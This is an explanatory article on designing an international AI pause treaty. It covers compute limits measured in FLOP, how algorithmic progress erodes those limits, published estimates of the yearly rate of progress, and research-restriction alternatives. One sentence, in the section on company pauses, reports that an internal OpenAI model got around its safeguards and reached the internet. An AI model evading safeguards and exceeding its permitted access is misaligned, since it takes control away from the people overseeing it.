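# Designing an AI pause agreement that withstands algorithmic progress: compute limits and the alternatives

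## What a pause agreement could limit

An international agreement to pause artificial intelligence (AI) development would be a treaty, or a looser arrangement between governments, under which states temporarily stop building more capable AI and check that the others have stopped too. Most people who have drafted one worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they expect nobody could control with present knowledge. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. They think a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between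 the great powers, but concede that it would forgo real benefits and impose costs on industry.

A pause agreement has to limit something specific that inspectors can count or test, because "AI development" is too vague to inspect. The usual choice is the amount of computation used to train a model, since large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But as methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a limit fixed at signing protects less over time.

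### Training, FLOP and chips

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A big model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training sets their values. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts each next token, and an automatic procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In post-training, developers train the model further on smaller sets of good examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure reinforces whatever led to success. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model answers questions and carries out work for its users, a stage called inference.

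A rule about training has to cover the right stages. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This includes pre-training and post-training, but not writing a better prompt for a finished model. The draft sets a lower limit for post-training and counts all further training of models older than the treaty as post-training, which restricts how much more a developer could train an existing model.

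The unit of measurement is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures the size of the run. For the pre-training of an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To produce a guess at one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, another 4. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

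The rule has gaps. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then N should count only that fraction. The rule also leaves out post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a great deal of text during training, so the training run includes inference computation, and a treaty has to state whether it counts. The FLOP also needs a definition, because chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers and work faster with shorter ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) specified 32-bit operations. The If Anyone Builds It draft uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains little by switching formats.

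Runs of this size need AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications side by side. Chips differ in speed, so drafters state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 as the yardstick. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives the H100's rated speed as 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit format. At half that speed, one H100 would need about 400 years for the run in the example above, and ten thousand would need about fifteen days. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Chip production is also very concentrated. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes. Inspectors therefore have far fewer places to watch than they would if they were tracking software.

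### Why one limit leaves other routes open

The three inputs to AI progress are compute, data and algorithms, which here means all the methods developers use to train a model. Data and algorithms overlap. Choosing better training text, or generating artificial text for a model to learn from, involves both, and Scher and colleagues treat improvements in the two together. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, since researchers usually find out whether a new method works by running experiments on chips. But a limit on the size of training runs still lets developers look for better network designs, faster training procedures and cleaner datasets, and use them in runs of permitted size.

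Algorithmic progress here means improvement in methods and data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Miotti's definition also includes savings in time and money, and any gain in capability. He defined it more broadly because some gains, such as those from new prompting techniques, come after training. Limits on training compute don't restrict those gains.

The danger level is the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, that would be enough to produce a system the agreement is meant to prevent, using the methods available at the time. Nobody knows its value. A compute limit works only while it is below the danger level. Algorithmic progress lowers the danger level while the limit stays the same, and this weakening of the limit is called erosion. Better hardware leaves the danger level unchanged but makes it cheaper to reach and easier to reach in secret.

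To test each kind of limit, suppose that in year two of a pause somebody publishes a method that cuts the training compute needed for any capability by a factor of ten. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Before the discovery, a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in Miotti's treaty, would therefore prohibit training a new model of that kind from scratch. Afterwards, an equally capable model would take about 4 or 5 × 10^23 FLOP and be legal. A training run at the limit would produce capabilities that required 10^25 FLOP when the pause began.

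How serious this is depends on the danger level when the pause began, which nobody knows. If it was 10^27, it falls to 10^26, and the limit of 10^24 keeps a hundredfold margin. If it was 5 × 10^24, it falls to 5 × 10^23, which is below the limit, so the limit fails on the day of publication even though no one has broken a rule.

### The candidate targets

Drafters and their critics have looked at five things that an agreement could limit:

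- Training compute: states forbid training runs above a stated number of FLOP.
- Capability or risk: states forbid models that can do certain things, or that pose more than a certain risk, as measured by tests and regardless of the compute behind them.
- Research activity: states prohibit specified kinds of AI research, so that the methods themselves stop improving.
- Research resources: states leave the subjects of research alone and cap what goes into it, above all the computing capacity for experiments.
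- Chip supply: states restrict the production and stock of AI chips, so that fewer people have the hardware for a forbidden run at all.

An agreement can combine several of these, and the drafts have come to do so.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, built his treaty around compute. States would prohibit the development, use and possession, civilian or military, of any system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers working between 10^21 FLOP (the "Danger Threshold") and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence whatever their compute, but the treaty defines each only in words and gives no test for recognising them. Read literally, the ban on possession would have required states to take GPT-4 out of service, since OpenAI had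 already released it in March 2023 and MIRI lists it as the first model above 10^25 FLOP.

Article III of Miotti's treaty acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and it requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Miotti wrote in his summary of the article that the thresholds will need to come down, but the article itself doesn't require the parties to lower them. If the parties cannot agree, the threshold stays at 10^24. An international agency would eventually take over the adjustments, but the parties would still have to negotiate its creation. If the tenfold discovery came just after an annual meeting, the old threshold could remain in force for most of a year. The treaty also does nothing to slow such a discovery, because no article restricts research on algorithms.

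In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that would restrict research as well as compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, monitor smaller runs, and legally prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification. Scher and colleagues reasoned that better algorithms and software could keep making models more capable even if nobody conducted a large training run. They judged the agreement technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately, but acknowledged that later advances in AI could make it less effective.

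In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the next big proposal, a scenario called *AI 2040*. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, developers publish all their AI research while capabilities rise slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the launch post, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do. The plan is more a slowdown than a halt, and Axios' *First look* quotes its call for Washington and Beijing to agree on a "verified slowdown".

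Later the same month, employees of the AI companies joined in with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their employers believe they may be close to automating AI research, and the signers see a real risk that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

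The letter's website listed 1,171 signers at one count, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* put the number above 1,200 and noted that the signers call for neither a stop nor a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the shared text in a personal comment, describing a deadly race that no individual actor will leave unilaterally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to begin designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing.

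The letter does not specify what an agreement should limit. Its subject, automated research, is still relevant to that choice because it would speed up algorithmic progress, which a compute limit does not restrict.

### Where governments stand

No government was publicly reported to have agreed to pause AI development as of the start of December 2026. The closest the United States and China have come is an understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, citing US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither side put it in a written statement, and it would not restrict model training. In the same period, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. One member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari,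 has called for a pause.

Multilateral talks have gone slowly even on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject. A United Nations conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others.

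The only pauses so far are ones that companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September 2026 after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also asked for the US government to have the power to pause development for safety reasons, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The companies' pauses are short, and they can reverse them at any time.

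Amodei does not want a general pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes him as calling one "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits and that developers can make it safe. Lifland, one of the people behind Plan A, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not provide enough time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic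 said in June that a real pause would need the major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

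## How fast algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute limit

A fixed compute limit works for longer the further it starts below the danger level and the more slowly that level falls. Nobody knows the danger level, and published estimates of how fast it falls range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 a year.

### The erosion formula

Write D for the danger level when the pause begins and C for the limit, both in FLOP. (In the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D the same letters stood for training compute and training tokens.) Suppose that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for any capability by a factor g each year. After t years the danger level has fallen to D / g^t. The limit fails when the danger level reaches C, which happens when g^t = D/C. Solving for t gives the limit's lifetime T in years:

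T = ln(D/C) / ln(g)

If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and the danger level is, purely for illustration, 10^27, the limit starts with a thousandfold margin. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of g = 3 each year, the limit lasts ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years. The table shows how long the same limit lasts for other rates and danger levels.

| Yearly reduction (g) | Time for the danger level to halve | Lifetime if D = 10^26 | Lifetime if D = 10^27 | Lifetime if D = 10^28 |
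|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

These lifetimes are useful for comparing rates and margins, but they are not forecasts, because D is unknown. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the 10^24 limit as a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is not enough for superintelligence. Scaling laws predict how much better a model gets at guessing the next token as training compute grows, but not when a model becomes able to automate AI research. They also hold only while algorithms and data stay the same.

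Algorithmic progress also erodes the margin before the agreement takes effect. MIRI imagined its draft taking effect one or two years after publication. If ratification takes two years after negotiators settle on a limit, threefold yearly progress shrinks the margin by a factor of 9 before the limit applies. Sixteenfold yearly progress shrinks it by a factor of 256, and the thousandfold margin in the example would then last about six months after ratification.

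### Estimates of the yearly rate

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A compute limit set in 2020 at GPT-3's level would have permitted the newer model. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the improvement in this case at 2- to 5-fold per year.

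Larger estimates need many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, with scores on standard collections of text. The score was the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They started from a scaling law:

loss = A / N^α + B / S^β

N is the number of parameters, S is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers accounted for progress over time by assuming that a parameter or token in a later year has the same effect as a larger number of them in an earlier year, and that the effective numbers of both grow exponentially. Compute is proportional to N × S, so the sum of the two growth rates is the growth rate of effective compute. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left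 out of the fit.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. In the example with D = 10^27, the limit would then last about seven years, with a range of just under four to about twelve years across the confidence interval.

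The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. The method also cannot separate better algorithms from better data, but that distinction hardly matters for a compute limit. In his review, Ho raises a more serious problem. One of his own papers wrongly assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

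Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with performance on tasks. Individual benchmarks are a poor guide over long periods, because models soon get nearly everything right, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. For that they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes of model trained in the same way, and fitted:

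capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the slope within a generation and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The slope from the first generation implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 5 times a year. The second generation gives about 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got about 9 times a year.

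The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen capability levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. He did not use an equation relating capability to compute. In the median line, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more came to 57, which he rounded to 60. His overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

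The individual lines range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, which one commenter on the full version of Scher's post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also objected to the inclusion of Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their capabilities and so made later models look more efficient. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection. Developers may still have tuned newer models to the tests, and the method doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models use on each answer. Even so, the commenter expected the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model to fall about thirteenfold in the following year, which is close to Scher's median.

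Most publications from 2026 reuse these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 3 to 6. The newest, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cites the 2024 result alongside a study of falling prices for answering science, mathematics and programming questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that study also finds about 3 times a year. But it measures the cost of using models, which is at best indirect evidence about the cost of training them. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times a year, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

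Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, the limit in the example would last three years, and the interval gives a range from under two years to ten. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to methods that all developers share, over a period in which frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. But it also finds that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. The danger level therefore varies by developer, and the relevant one for a treaty is that of the most efficient developer. If that developer's methods leak, the danger level drops for everyone else without any new research.

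### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Frontier progress is how far better methods would take the best models beyond existing capabilities with a given amount of compute. Scher measured only catch-up progress and warned against treating the two as the same.

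Catching up with existing models is probably faster, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). Ho's review cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Knowing that a capability is possible also helps. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate because the smaller model's total doesn't include the compute behind the larger one. Scher objected that developers will use existing models to train new ones.

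For a pause on superintelligence, the formula should use the frontier rate, because nobody has built a system at the danger level that developers could distil. As Ho points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for known capabilities but doesn't give a developer higher capabilities than the largest runs have already reached. The table's bottom row is therefore a pessimistic case, and rates between 3 and 10 look more relevant. The evidence for those rates is weak too, because measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing what developers could have achieved with old methods and far more compute, and nobody ran that experiment.

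The catch-up rate still matters if the parties already worry about what existing models can do. MIRI's draft lets people keep using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, and developers could use those models as teachers for new ones below the limit. Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba shows how fast catch-up can be. Seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 limit would have prohibited training the older model but allowed the newer one. Catch-up would also matter if one state broke the agreement and built a forbidden system, because others could copy it with much less compute.

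### Sudden jumps and the tenfold case

The formula assumes steady progress, but some improvements arrive all at once. The largest well-studied one is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added a separate term for it to their equation and found that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A 7.2-fold cut equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate they estimated.

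Progress may be even more concentrated than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attribute 72% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, the previous design, to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. They describe long stretches of small refinements between rare changes of design.

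They also found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, from about 6-fold for runs of 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that holds generally, the usual assumption that better algorithms multiply the value of compute equally at every scale is wrong, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues. The danger level would then fall more slowly as it reached smaller runs, and the lifetimes in the table would be too short. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the estimates for today's models extrapolate across five further orders of magnitude. Whether algorithms would keep improving under a limit is a separate question.

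Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, brought another jump in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes them as an improvement as big as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Ho's review estimates the gain at roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics.

The test case for every kind of limit, a tenfold discovery in year two of a pause, is therefore demanding but not outlandish. It goes further than the reasoning models did because it applies to every capability. The historical averages also already include past jumps, so adding another is a stress test, not a prediction.

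The discovery immediately cuts the margin by a factor of ten. The limit then fails ln(10)/ln(g) years sooner, which is 2.1 years at g = 3, 1.3 at 6, 0.8 at 16 and 0.6 at 60. This is the same as moving one column to the left in the table. With D = 10^27 and g = 3, the limit lasts 4.2 years instead of 6.3.

The loss looks smaller at high rates of progress because developers would soon have made the same tenfold gain anyway, but there may be no time left to react. With g = 16, steady progress reduces the thousandfold margin to tenfold after about 1.7 years, so if the discovery is published in the last months of year two, the limit fails that day. With g = 60, the limit fails after about 20 months even without an unusual discovery.

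### Faster and cheaper chips

Faster chips don't change a limit stated in FLOP, but they make a forbidden run cheaper, smaller and easier to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *From AGI to ASI* also puts the average over six decades at about 50% a year.

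MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. At the same price per FLOP, a run at the hypothetical danger level of 10^27 would cost a billion. If the hardware trend continued for three years and algorithms didn't improve, the dangerous run would cost about $300 million. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the danger level would fall to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the cost to about $11 million. The danger level would still be 37 times the limit of 10^24, so no legal run could produce the dangerous system, but many more people could afford an illegal one.

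A covert project would also need far fewer chips. By MIRI's calculation, sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP in a single year takes about 32,000 H100s, which would be hard to conceal. After three years in which algorithms became three times more efficient each year, about 1,200 H100s could match that run's results. Chips twice as fast would halve that number to about 600, and a discovery that made training another ten times more efficient would reduce it to about 60.

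MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That allowance doesn't grow when chips get faster, because it is measured in computing capacity. But sixteen H100s cost $500,000 in 2025. On the current trend, the same capacity would cost about $150,000 three years later, so inspectors would have more small clusters to worry about.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, distinguishes two ways algorithmic progress undermines a compute limit. Developers may be able to train dangerous models on monitored chips without exceeding the limit, or on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. He thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, and he rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. States could respond to dangerous runs below the limit by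 lowering it, but that would not stop somebody with a hidden cluster.

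## Whether algorithms would keep improving under a compute limit

The rates in the erosion formula come from a period when developers had more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. A pause would stop the growth of training runs, and nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve without that growth.

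More compute could have driven algorithmic progress by allowing larger training runs, in which some methods save more compute, and by allowing more experiments. A limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run stops the first effect once runs reach the limit. It barely reduces the second, because a developer with a large data centre can keep running experiments below the limit.

### Methods that pay off at scale

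The main evidence for a strong slowdown is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for a decade of progress by measuring the contributions of individual changes. They took a small modern transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the parameters or the way the network represents word order. After each swap, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut it by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, although multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7. Even with allowances for better data and other things they did not test, the total stayed below 100, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000 for 2012 to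 2023.

To explain the gap, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. Apart from a floor that no model can get below, the loss of each design roughly follows

loss = k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and k and a are constants for that design. If an old and a new design share the same exponent a, the new one saves the same factor at every scale. If the new design has a larger exponent b, the factor it saves grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the compute the old design would have needed. Transformers turned out to have a clearly larger exponent than LSTMs. A modern transformer and one with 2017-style components had almost the same exponent.

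The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together they cut it by a factor of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88% of the combined reduction in logarithmic terms.

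Measured progress can therefore result from increased spending on compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that share one design but are trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Progress of this kind would end once a compute limit stopped training runs from growing.

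A compute limit may also make new methods harder to find. A method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small one, and researchers who cannot try it at scale may drop it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google on the opposite problem, where many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Researchers therefore need large runs to tell good ideas from bad ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

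This evidence is weaker than it first looks for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because that limit is about 77 times the budget to which the researchers extrapolated. Developers could have made nearly all the progress in the reconstruction without exceeding it. The exact factors also depend on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, and the study leaves out reasoning models and everything else after 2023. The broad conclusion is more robust, since the same two changes still account for most of the gain when the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

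### Methods that researchers found cheaply

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training methods, which he drew from the published descriptions of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. For each method, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

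Barnett then asked which methods researchers could still have developed under a cap on their resources. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a cap on total FLOP at the level of GPT-2's training, roughly 10^21. Both caps are far stricter than a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

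His count misses a good deal of compute. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, and he did not include the earlier research behind a method or later tests at larger scale. The list also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to limit their use, so they might have managed with less compute.

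The list is also an imperfect guide to erosion. Barnett counted methods without measuring how much compute each one saves, so half the methods could account for most of the progress or very little of it. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP to develop because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently. These mostly make a run faster without reducing its FLOP, so they would help a covert project but hardly lower the danger level.

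Discoveries that need little compute may be getting rarer. Excluding methods that needed almost no FLOP, the compute used to develop a method rose about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the price of compute fell. If that continued to 2028, developing the median method would take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. But Barnett's figure adds up all the experiments in a paper, while a treaty limit applies to each run, so a project of that size could still be legal.

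Barnett disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. The transformer is the clearest case of a method whose benefit grows with scale, and it was also among those that took the least compute to invent. Its inventors could see on eight chips that it was better, and other developers learned how much better in far larger runs. A small laboratory could find the next such method during a pause, but no one could legally test it above the limit. If the tenfold discovery were made this way, the parties might not know whether the saving held at the danger level.

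*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that capabilities would keep rising if compute suddenly stopped growing. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips, with comparable or worse results. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it excludes the experiments behind the model's design. The comparison therefore shows how much less compute a developer can use in the final training run, but doesn't measure how much the research requires.

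### A new paradigm

All this evidence is about language models and their immediate predecessors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a version of an older scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months at most, using very little compute. He thinks the obstacle is a missing idea, which researchers are likely to find by playing with toy models and publishing the results. Once they find it, he expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

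If Byrnes is right, a single discovery could lower the danger level from somewhere above 10^24 FLOP to far below it. A compute limit would prevent the discovery only if it were low enough to stop even toy experiments.

The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a paradigm already, given how much money it would make. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when the potential profits are so large. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and a baseball bat redesigned in 2025, but these are poor analogies for a field with thousands of well-funded researchers. Other critics point out that shrinking a known recipe to run on a few chips is much easier than discovering it on a few chips. Byrnes was still predicting a qualitatively different next generation of AI in a later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*.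 Past rates of progress can't show whether he is right, because he is predicting a break with them.

### Labour and experiment compute

For ordinary research, the effect of a shortage of chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed of algorithmic progress as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

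Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and when it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. A λ below 1 allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The function F combines compute and labour into research effort:

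F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ gives the importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, both start at 1, and compute then stays fixed while labour grows a thousandfold. Research effort grows 266-fold if σ = 2 and 32-fold if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, it only doubles, and no amount of extra labour could do more than that, because the experiments have become the bottleneck.

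Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, when compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company increased its compute per employee in response, the better it must be able to use compute in place of people, and the higher σ is. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that research could continue well without more chips.

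They also tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. K is then the number of such experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ so much because a FLOP became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, since frontier runs grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell.

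Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven other economists a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments.

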